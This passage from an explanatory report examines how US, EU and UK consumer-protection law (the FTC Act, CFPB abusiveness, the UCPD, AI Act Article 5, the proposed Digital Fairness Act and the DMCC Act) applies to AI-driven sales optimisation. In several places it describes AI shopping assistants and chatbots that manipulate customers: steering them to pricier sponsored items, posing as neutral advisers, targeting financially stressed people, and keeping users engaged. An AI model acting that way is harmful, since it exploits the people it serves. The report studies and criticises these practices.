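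## What does US law count as unfair, deceptive or abusive?

US law has no general ban on manipulating customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds a ban on "abusive" practices in consumer finance. A truthful offer that arrives when a customer is least able to resist it may not deceive anyone, so a case against it usually has to show that it is unfair or abusive.

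### Unfairness as a test of injury

Congress left "unfair" undefined because it expected sellers to find a way around any list of forbidden practices. By 1964 the FTC considered whether a practice injured consumers, violated public policy or was unethical. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC dropped the ethical test, reasoning that truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. Manipulation can be an exception, since it can wrong a customer who loses no money.

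Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994. The FTC can now call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Public policy can support such a finding but cannot be its main basis.

*Substantial injury* usually means lost money. The FTC disregards trivial or speculative harm, and emotional harm rarely counts. A significant risk of concrete harm can qualify, and so can a small loss if it falls on many people. In 1988, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Orkin, a pest control company that had raised the annual fees of about 207,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed fee. The increases brought in over $7 million, or roughly $34 per customer.

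To judge whether *benefits outweigh the injury*, the FTC looks at a practice's net effects. It also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. A net figure doesn't show which consumers gain and which lose. Suppose 100 credit card customers each pay $90 in late fees they did not foresee, and competition forces the company to spend that $9,000 on $10 discounts for 900 other customers. The company could argue that consumers as a whole have lost nothing, even though the customers who misjudged their own behaviour paid for the other customers' discounts.

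### Could the customer have avoided it?

People can refuse most sales offers, so the hardest element to prove is often that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The FTC normally expects consumers to compare alternatives and protect themselves, and it wrote in 1980 that it does not aim "to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". It acts when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. The phrase "takes advantage of" could cover a seller who exploits a weakness the customer already had.

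The FTC gave three examples of such conduct. A seller may withhold information that buyers need to compare products. It may use open coercion, like a company that took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Or it may exercise "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", for instance by promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

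A footnote in the statement considerably narrows the idea of undue influence. The cancer case mainly involved deception, and the FTC conceded that undue influence in advertising is hard to define. It therefore uses this theory only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". Targeting by a betting company of people who are struggling to stop sounds close to undue influence, but a polite, truthful message that a person can delete would be hard to fit into that description.

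Courts have nevertheless accepted that people cannot always avoid harm from contracts they chose to sign. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld an FTC rule that restricted two terms in consumer loans. One let lenders collect a defaulting borrower's wages from an employer without going to court, and the other let them seize household goods. Lenders had argued that the FTC could not improve people's bargains unless a seller had used deceit, coercion or concealment. The court disagreed. Most lenders used the same terms, so borrowers could not easily shop for better ones, and borrowers usually defaulted because of events beyond their control, such as losing a job.

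In the Orkin case, the court explained that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to prevent it. Naive consumers could argue that, although they could have refused the contract, they had no reason to expect the harm because they did not foresee their own behaviour. A company would reply that the late fee was printed in the contract, and that consumers' optimism about their own habits is not an obstacle the seller can be blamed for using.

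Sophisticated consumers foresee that they will give in, which makes the injury look avoidable. Foresight may not help them resist, but they could delete the app or close the account in advance. The FTC's 1980 statement accepts that some precautions are too expensive to expect of people, such as hiring experts to test products or suing for damages. It does not discuss self-control.

### Deception and the reasonable consumer

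Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to measure anyone's loss separately, because it presumes that people who would otherwise have chosen differently were injured.

A company is not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. The FTC has also found deception where a salesperson misrepresented why they were contacting a customer, which could be relevant to a chatbot falsely presented as a neutral adviser.

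The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. The chatbots in the e-book experiment relied heavily on superlatives and rarely made things up, so the FTC might not act against much of what they wrote. A stated opinion can be deceptive if the seller does not honestly hold it, but it is unclear how an investigator would apply that test to a language model. The FTC is also slower to sue over products that are cheap, easy to judge and bought often, since a seller who misleads people about them loses repeat customers.

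When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. For example, it judges the marketing of a cure to terminally ill people by how the marketing affects them, and a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know.

This rule could become important for software that selects who receives an offer. Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 would misread a certain offer. If the company sends it to everyone, 2% of the audience misreads it, and the company can call them an unrepresentative few. Now suppose the software learns who responds and sends the offer to only 3,000 people, including 1,800 of those who would misread it. Misreading is now the normal reaction, at 60% of the audience, although slightly fewer people are misled.

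The FTC's own examples are easily identified groups, such as children and older people. An algorithm may find susceptible customers without labelling them as a group, and the FTC would then have to identify the group from the company's records. It would also have to show that something misled them, and a problem gambler who receives an accurate description of a bonus may fully understand it.

### Abusive practices in consumer finance

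A practice can be abusive without a misleading claim. It is abusive if it fits any row of this table. The examples are invented.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition | A lender hides the renewal fee behind several links |
| Takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding of material risks, costs or conditions | A lender sees that a borrower has misread the total cost and hurries them to sign |
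| Takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their interests in selecting or using a product | A lender presses a new loan on someone who has no practical way to refuse |
| Takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests | A financial adviser recommends a worse product for a commission |

The definition of "abusive" requires a consumer's reliance on the company to be reasonable, but it does not require their lack of understanding to be reasonable, so a borrower who should have read the contract more carefully can still have a case. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023) added that the agency does not have to prove substantial injury. The definition also does not require the agency to show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm or that benefits did not outweigh it.

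The part of the abusiveness test that comes closest to exploitation of weakness concerns consumers' inability to protect their interests. In 2014, the payday lender ACE Cash Express agreed to pay $10 million in a settlement with the CFPB. The CFPB found that ACE had created a false sense of urgency to push borrowers who could not repay one loan into taking another, and that this took unreasonable advantage of their inability to protect themselves. ACE's training manual contained a diagram of this cycle of borrowing. But its collectors also used threats and harassment, so the case does not establish that a friendly, truthful offer to the same borrowers would have been abusive.

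The statute does not define "inability". The 2023 statement associated it with unequal bargaining power, which suggests a borrower with no practical alternative. It is less clear whether the term covers a borrower who has alternatives but struggles to resist a tempting offer. A lender would say that this borrower was able to protect their interests and failed to. The CFPB could reply that if the lender's own data predict that failure, the lender is taking advantage of it. Whether the advantage is also "unreasonable" would still be a matter of judgement.

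The standard applies only to consumer financial products and services. It can cover a payday loan or a buy-now-pay-later plan, but it doesn't cover an ordinary shop or betting company unless that business also provides a financial product such as credit.

### The CFPB's retreat

The CFPB withdrew its 2023 statement in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). It had already adopted and rescinded an earlier statement on the same subject. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* points out that the CFPB did not dispute the reasoning in any of the documents in its notice.

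The statute has not changed, so abusive practices are still illegal, and state attorneys general can enforce the ban. But the CFPB has become much less active. The agency reported closing numerous investigations and dropping nearly twenty cases inherited from its previous leadership (*Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025*). In June 2026 an appeals court blocked an immediate cut of about two-thirds of its staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*). In September a federal judge became the third judge to rule that the administration's attempt to stop the agency's funding was unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

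The definition may also change. Russell Vought, then the CFPB's acting director, asked Congress in July 2026 to define unfair, deceptive and abusive practices more clearly, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Vought calls for more CFPB oversight, says open banking proposal coming soon* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee's draft bill, the *Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act of 2026*, contains a section on "undefined descriptions of abusive acts". The CFPB is considering its own rule, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists it at the earliest stage.

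### AI and cancellation at the FTC

In a note for the OECD in June 2026, the FTC described its approach to AI as targeted enforcement that avoids burdensome regulation. Its recent AI cases mostly concern false claims about products. Workado, for example, advertised its tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text, but independent testing found 53% accuracy.

The FTC's case against Cleo AI is closer to the subject of spending. Cleo, a cash advance app, agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million after the FTC alleged that it had misled customers about how much money they could get and how quickly. The FTC also alleged that Cleo made its subscription hard to cancel. The allegations did not cover when Cleo offered people money or how it predicted they would need it.

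In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI systems that suppress accurate information. Sayyed (2026) describes the proposal's use of deception law as consistent with decades of cases about new technologies. The proposal concerns the accuracy of what AI systems tell people, which is separate from whether accurate answers push them to spend.

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The court did not endorse difficult cancellation processes.

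In March 2026 the FTC began again, asking the public whether it should revise its older subscription rule. Meanwhile, it has continued to sue under the law it used against Amazon Prime. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) mentions cases against Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, supports narrow rules that address a clearly defined market failure but opposes rules that try to remake the economy.

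### Personalized prices

A company that charges customers different prices may have to tell them so. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), released on 19 August, applies where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data. In such cases, the company should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, what the price is based on and what types of data the company uses. Failing to do so would probably be unfair or deceptive.

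The FTC reasons that people who know about personalized pricing can use private browsing, try another shop or decide not to buy. Hiding it deprives shoppers of those options, so the higher price becomes harder to avoid. Telling them only that a price is "specially selected" would be too vague.

In many of the FTC's examples, a company takes advantage of a customer's need. A hotel charges a guest more because data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral. A ride-hailing company raises the fare to a hospital for someone who appears to have a life-threatening condition. A retailer charges more for security cameras because court records show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime. In each example, the FTC objects to charging more without adequate disclosure. It expressly takes no position on whether some personalized prices would be unfair even with full disclosure.

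In the proposal, the FTC accepts that the price of credit has to vary with each borrower's risk, and that customers expect this. The proposal does not cover the timing or wording of offers if everyone pays the same price. Even a final version would not bind companies, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a practice broke an existing law.

States have gone further. New York requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* reports that Maryland passed the first state bans on such pricing in April 2026. More than 60 state bills to ban personalized pricing or require its disclosure were pending that month, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). Section 5 does not by its own terms override state law, as the think tank TechFreedom (2026) argued when the FTC was preparing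 its AI statement.

### How far should unfairness reach?

Those who want a narrow test often begin with the 1970s. In a 2003 speech, Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency had misused unfairness to enforce its own view of public policy. In 1978 it proposed restrictions on television advertising to young children, and a newspaper editorial mocked the agency as a "national nanny". Congress reacted strongly, and the 1980 statement followed. Beales still wanted the FTC to use unfairness, and thought it had become too reluctant to do so in the 1990s. He argued that it should weigh costs against benefits.

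Luke Herrine's *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021) disputes this history. Herrine argues that Congress had deliberately given the FTC the broad power it was using, and that business opposition and a wider political turn against regulation caused the backlash. Later officials treated unfairness as a way to protect consumer choice, although the law allows a broader understanding of what makes a market fair.

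In *After Notice and Choice* (2025), Lina Khan, Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, who held senior posts at the FTC under President Biden, make the more practical argument that the FTC should use its unfairness authority to limit harmful data practices directly. Companies have long defended their use of personal data by pointing out that customers received a notice and could refuse, but Khan and colleagues argue that people cannot realistically read or negotiate these terms. If they are right, clicking to accept the terms would not show that a customer could reasonably have avoided what the company did with the data.

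Current officials put more weight on what customers might lose from such limits. Mufarrige cites research in which shoppers returned fewer products when a site personalized what it showed them, and suggests that buyers often care less about privacy than about price or function. But the FTC still pursues unfairness claims. Two of the three counts in its complaint against Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, alleged unfair practices. The company settled in February 2026.

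Some economists and lawyers think even the FTC's pricing proposal goes too far. Gilman (2026), in *Fine Print for Every Price*, cites a study of a European taxi platform in which personalized pricing made 62.5% of riders better off, slightly lowered average prices and expanded the market by up to 7.6%. Riders as a group still lost slightly, because the platform charged more to those least likely to go elsewhere. Gilman argues that such mixed results justify investigating case by case, rather than adopting a general presumption that undisclosed personalization is illegal. Disclosure also has costs, and may reduce the benefits by changing how people shop.

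The privacy group EPIC and several consumer organizations want personalized pricing banned. They told the FTC in September that it meets every element of the unfairness test, and that disclosure neither lowers the price nor gives people a realistic way to act on the information. The taxi study counts against so broad a claim, since most riders gained. It counts less against a case about the riders who paid more, but the statute requires the FTC to weigh their losses against everyone else's gains.

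Both camps are bound by the 1994 statute, which leaves little room for a ban based on ethics alone, and by the D.C. Circuit's decision, which makes it hard to limit unfairness to lies, threats and concealment. They therefore disagree largely about when having a choice really protects people. A hotel guest who learns that the price rose because of a funeral can try the hotel across the street, but a patient who learns that the price of a ride to hospital rose because of the emergency probably has to pay it.

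## What do EU and UK law ask of a sales practice?

Under the US unfairness test, the patient's higher fare matters only if it is a substantial injury that is not outweighed by benefits to other people. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), adopted in 2005, instead bans selling methods that are likely to distort what people decide to buy, keep or cancel. An authority applying it doesn't have to prove that anyone ended up poorer, or weigh one customer's loss against another's gain.

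UK law grew out of the same directive. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with the Digital Fairness Act, which would keep the existing tests and add rules for online selling. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text.

### Four ways to break the directive

The UCPD applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere. The European Commission's official proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), calls the directive a general safety net. A practice can breach the directive in four ways.

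| Route | What an authority has to show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist | That the practice is on the list | A shop falsely states that an offer ends tonight |
| Misleading practice | That false or missing information is likely to change a decision | A lending app leaves out the renewal fee |
| Aggressive practice | That harassment, coercion or undue influence is likely to impair free choice significantly and so change a decision | A gym makes members argue with three managers before they can leave |
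| General clause | That the practice falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to distort decisions materially | An app places "buy" where people tend to press it by accident |

The blacklist is the simplest part of the law to enforce, because a listed practice is unfair whatever its effect. One entry bans search results that hide paid placement. A shopping assistant that labels its sponsored items would comply with this entry, although labels made little difference in the e-book experiment.

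The other three routes all refer to a *transactional decision*, which includes a decision to do nothing, so a subscriber who gives up on cancelling has made one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the new act would also count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. That would cover the companion apps that keep people talking after they say goodbye, even if nobody pays for the extra minutes.

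*Professional diligence* means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a business, judged by honest market practice, good faith or both. The reference to market practice could be a weakness. If every retailer lets software choose when to send its messages, a retailer can argue that this is honest market practice, and an authority would have to rely on the good faith standard to answer it.

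A sales practice *materially distorts* a decision if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make one they otherwise would not have made. Companies already measure whether their messages change decisions. If a message raises a customer's chance of buying from 2% to 8%, an uplift model implies that about three-quarters of the resulting purchases would not have happened without it. But an honest announcement of a sale also raises the chance of buying. It differs from a distorting message only because it does not impair the customer's ability to make an informed decision, and sales data do not measure that impairment.

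A sales practice can be aggressive through *undue influence*, even without threats. Undue influence means using a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities consider factors such as the timing of the practice and any burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. The factor about obstacles fits system E, the subscription with tuned cancellation steps, better than most of the philosophers' definitions of manipulation did.

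Another factor is whether the business exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the person's judgement. Here, the UCPD requires the business to have been aware of it. A lender that reads a customer's email about a bereavement meets this requirement, but it is much less clear that a lender is aware of something its model has inferred and no employee has seen.

### The average consumer has biases too

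Authorities usually judge a practice by its likely effect on the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, so a court can apply it without commissioning a survey. If a business directs a practice at a particular group, the standard becomes the average member of that group. Narrowing the audience can therefore make an offer unlawful, as it can under the FTC's rule on targeted audiences.

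A further rule protects vulnerable groups even if the business did not target them. If a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to it, and the business could reasonably have foreseen this, authorities judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The UCPD lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. It doesn't list debt, and a person who is well informed and careful for most of the month may not be in the days before payday.

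In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational actor of economic theory or someone with limited rationality. An Italian bank had offered people a personal loan together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority called this aggressive and wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. One concern was *framing*: customers who see two products side by side may assume that they need one to get the other.

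The Court of Justice kept the usual definition of the average consumer but held that it does not rule out cognitive biases impairing that consumer's decisions. It also held that selling the two products together is not always aggressive or unfair, so an authority has to show that the particular practice distorted decisions. An authority that shows this may require a pause between the signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

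An authority could therefore use experiments on present bias or late fees as evidence of how a reasonable customer would behave. But it could not argue that deferred payment is unfair simply because present-biased people accept it, since the jacket shopper would have that bias whatever the shop did. It would have to identify something the shop did that made an informed decision harder.

### Two bans in the AI Act

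Two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), could also cover a spending optimizer. Both took effect in February 2025.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
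| Objective or effect | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Result | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to a person or group | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to the person or someone else |

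The words "objective or effect" matter for software that learns by trial, because an authority that can show the distortion happened does not have to prove that anyone intended it. "Purposefully" seems to point the other way, since a bandit algorithm only optimises for the number of sales. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025), which do not bind courts, resolve much of this tension. They accept that a system that learned manipulative techniques in training can fall under the first ban even if nobody intended it to learn them.

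The second ban doesn't require any manipulative technique, so a truthful and open offer can break it. That makes it the closest match in EU law to system C, the app that offers a loan when it predicts a shortfall. The guidelines give a very similar example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble with advertisements for predatory financial products. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness can also be a "specific economic situation". But because the example concerns predatory products, it does not settle whether the ban covers a price-capped loan to someone with a steady wage who runs short every fourth week.

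Addiction is not on the list of vulnerabilities. An addicted gambler might still count as vulnerable because of gambling debts, or if a court treated the addiction as a disability. An addicted gambler who still has savings would be harder to protect under this ban.

Financial loss counts as harm under both bans if it is significant. The guidelines list its severity, duration and reversibility, and the number of people affected, as factors to consider. The act's preamble adds that harm can build up over time. The first ban covers small, widespread losses more easily than the second because it mentions harm to a group, while the second mentions only persons. If software costs 100,000 people €30 each, they lose €3 million in total, but it is doubtful that any one of them has suffered significant harm. Orkin's overcharges, which were about the same size per customer, were easier to treat as harm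 under US law.

Ordinary advertising is meant to stay outside both bans. The preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and the guidelines add that using AI to match advertisements to people's preferences isn't inherently manipulative. Because the preamble's reassurance covers only lawful practices, whether it applies to an advertisement depends partly on whether the advertisement complies with the UCPD.

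Since August 2025, national authorities have had the power to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although several countries were late in naming theirs. None appears to have announced a fine under either ban by early December 2026, so nobody has tested how much financial harm counts as "significant".

### A broader idea of vulnerability

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would keep the UCPD's four routes and add a chapter of specific duties for online business. Breaking any of these duties would automatically be unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's article-by-article account, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

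One of the most important changes for people's finances is to an older provision, Article 5(3). In its list of what makes consumers vulnerable, the amendment would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keep age and credulity, and add any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That phrase comes from the UCPD's rule on aggressive practices, where the business has to be aware of the circumstance. Under Article 5(3), it would be enough that the business could reasonably foresee it.

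*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) reports that the technology industry group CCIA Europe reads the new wording as covering addiction and financial distress. If that reading is correct, an authority could judge system D's bonus by its effect on an average person with a gambling problem. But "of such gravity" is a high threshold. Someone who is tired and four days from payday has ordinary troubles, yet might respond to a late-night discount much as someone in a crisis would.

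Some critics think that no list of vulnerabilities will work. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, and that companies adapt to what they infer about each person. The social democrat MEP Christel Schaldemose similarly told a parliamentary committee that most people can be deceived online, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. The difficulty is to protect people at particular moments without treating everyone as vulnerable all the time. A law that did so would have to judge every advertisement by its effect on people at their weakest, which would restrict a good deal of harmless selling.

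### Must a company look for weakness in order to avoid it?

Industry objects to the new definition mainly on privacy grounds. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports that participants in a September roundtable warned that companies would have to collect or infer more personal information to identify vulnerable consumers. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more data than they need. IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers, argued before the proposal came out that limits based on vulnerability would amount to a ban on personalised advertising, because companies would need sensitive data about health or finances that they often cannot lawfully process.

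The objection has some force for a small shop that keeps only a list of orders. Such a shop could also reasonably say that it couldn't foresee a customer's distress. The objection has less force for a company like Sky Betting and Gaming, which was already profiling its customers in detail for marketing. IAB Europe also argues as if EU law gave health data and bank balances the same protection. A bank balance is personal data, but it isn't in one of the "special categories", such as health, religion and political opinions, that the law protects most strictly.

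That distinction limits Article 12 of the proposal, which covers advertising based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The article would ban such advertising if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if it uses special-category data. The ban might cover advertising aimed at people whose profile reveals an addiction, since addiction concerns health, but it would not cover advertising aimed at people predicted to run out of money within days.

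The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment, the official study of the proposal's likely effects, included a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban. According to Ströbele Romero, a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. An authority could still challenge an exploitative advertisement as aggressive or under the general clause, but it would have to prove the effect on people's decisions.

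Article 13 covers vulnerable adults, but only on pricing. It would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Both articles state that a business does not have to process extra personal data to find out, which resolves much of the privacy objection for advertising and pricing.

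"Reasonable certainty" may be very hard to prove about any one customer. In the earlier gambling example, only about one in five flags was correct, so the company could say that each flagged person probably had no disorder. But it could easily foresee that many people in the flagged group would have one. Article 5(3) is based on what a business could foresee about a group, so it suits such predictions better than Article 13 does.

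### Interfaces, games and the off switch

Article 10 would ban online interfaces across the EU that are likely to deceive or manipulate people or otherwise distort their economic decisions. The ban would apply to any business with a website or app. The earlier Digital Services Act has similar wording, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD already governs. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the UCPD never defined dark patterns, which left companies and authorities unsure which ones it prohibited.

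The proposal also adds ten dark patterns to the blacklist. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. The additions would help with designs that software arrived at by testing, because an authority could compare system E's cancellation pages with the list without having to work out why each of 140 people gave up.

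A list can also ban harmless practices. CCIA Europe's Alexandre Roure points out that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. An exception for security messages would fairly easily fix this. The Commission could add new patterns to the list by itself, through what EU law calls delegated acts. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should extend to the whole blacklist, since unfair selling happens in shops and on doorsteps too.

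The proposed rules for games are stricter for children than for adults. Sellers would have to show the real-money value of items priced in a game's own currency, and these currencies would be off by default for minors unless a parent approved. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that sellers would have to show the odds for paid loot boxes and let every player disable them, and could not offer them to under-18s. The games industry's two European trade bodies immediately called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and argued that it would undermine existing parental controls and spending tools (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026).

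Article 17 would mainly require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting businesses and users' experience. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argues that many adults like some of these features, such as daily streaks that keep them exercising or learning a language.

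Using an off switch is like deleting a shop's app a month before a tempting purchase. Sophisticated consumers have a reason to do it, but naive ones, who need the switch more, will tend to leave the feature on. If the feature were off by default, a person who wanted a streak could turn it on in a few seconds. But a company could respond with prompts to turn everything back on, as happened with cookies. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak fears that the off switch itself will become another cookie banner.

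Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to have such features off until they chose them. This suggests that many people who favour regulation would not be satisfied with just an option to turn the features off. It doesn't show what most users want, because people who answer consultations are not a random sample and the figure leaves out those who opposed action.

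### An agent with a second paymaster

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, including a retailer's own assistant. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the firm William Fry, explains that a person first using such an agent would choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some (such as those above a set price), or let the agent buy without confirmation. They could change this setting at any time.

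If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the setting would not apply, and the agent would have to disclose the conflict and get the person's confirmation each time. The lawyers regard this as a duty of loyalty, like the one a human agent owes a client. It would also give companies a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because only an agent without a conflict could buy things without asking the person to confirm.

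The rule would probably change less for system B, the assistant that promotes more expensive sponsored items. It prevents an agent from quietly spending someone's money on a sponsor's product, but the e-book experiment suggests that shoppers who have just heard why the more expensive item is better will often confirm the purchase. An assistant that only recommends products and can't conclude a contract would fall outside the definition. The article also excludes agents for financial services, even though the index fund experiment suggests that people find a chatbot's advice on such products especially hard to check.

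### New rules or better enforcement?

*EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that manipulative online marketing costs EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, and its finding that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use it. That is about €23 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. In the impact assessment, the estimated harm that the whole proposal could prevent is higher, at €13.7 billion a year, partly because it includes the value of lost time.

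Many companies say such practices are already illegal. Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission's consultation that existing law addresses these harms (European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). Three retail associations cite their own 2024 study, which found current rules largely adequate on dark patterns and recommended stronger enforcement (EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). They add that honest European shops would pay to comply with new duties that sellers outside the EU would ignore.

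Consumer groups draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. BEUC, the European association of consumer organisations, wants clear prohibitions. Its publication *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular sites and apps. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees with industry that the UCPD often prohibits these designs already, but blames their spread on the complicated assessment authorities must make before they can act.

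In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on keeping people engaged, which gives reason to doubt that enforcement of general rules could keep up. A company that tests a thousand versions of a page can produce a new one faster than an authority can analyse the last. A blacklist shortens that analysis for known tricks, but the authority must still prove distortion for any pattern that isn't on the list.

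The proposal would also let the Commission investigate and fine companies itself in large cross-border cases, because a regulation applies directly in all 27 EU countries. The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company that turns over €10 billion. In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep their present power to fine at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €40 million if the same company turned over €1 billion there. Retailers support a stronger role for the Commission in principle, provided its powers are clearly defined. The regulation would apply a year after it enters into force.

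### The UK's version

The UK kept its rules based on the UCPD when it left the EU, then replaced them with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The part on unfair selling took effect in April 2025. Like the UCPD, it is built around a blacklist, bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and a standard of professional diligence, and it uses the average consumer as its default benchmark.

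Its definition of vulnerability is broader than the UCPD's and simpler than the one the Commission has proposed. People may be vulnerable because of their age, physical or mental health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", which need not be grave. Being short of money before payday could therefore count. An authority would still have to identify a group particularly vulnerable to the practice and show that the business could reasonably have foreseen that vulnerability.

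The act also makes it unfair to omit certain important information, including the total price, from an invitation to buy, whether or not the omission changed anyone's decision. A British authority could therefore challenge a fee that appears late without an experiment like StubHub's. Separate rules on subscriptions, which the government scheduled to start later, require reminders before renewal and a straightforward way to cancel.

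The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It opened its first eight investigations under the new powers in November 2025. Two concerned extra charges at the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo, and others concerned whether retailers' time-limited sales ended when they were supposed to. Lenders also have to meet the FCA's Consumer Duty. RTM's case against his bookmaker depended on data protection law.

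In 2026 guidance for businesses, the CMA said that consumer law applies to AI agents just as it does to staff. A company that uses an agent to deal with customers is responsible for what the agent tells them, even if another company built it. This would matter to a retailer choosing a model for system B, because the flight-booking tests found that some models sell much harder than others under identical instructions. On the CMA's approach, the retailer couldn't blame the supplier for the difference.

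## Which harms would the current tests miss?

Holding a retailer responsible for its shopping assistant achieves little if the assistant's conduct is lawful. The table below applies four tests to the five example systems. It assumes that the companies tell the truth, show their prices and label sponsored items, and that their software has learned from past sales whom to approach and when. System A therefore sends its discount reminder late at night just before payday, when people buy most.

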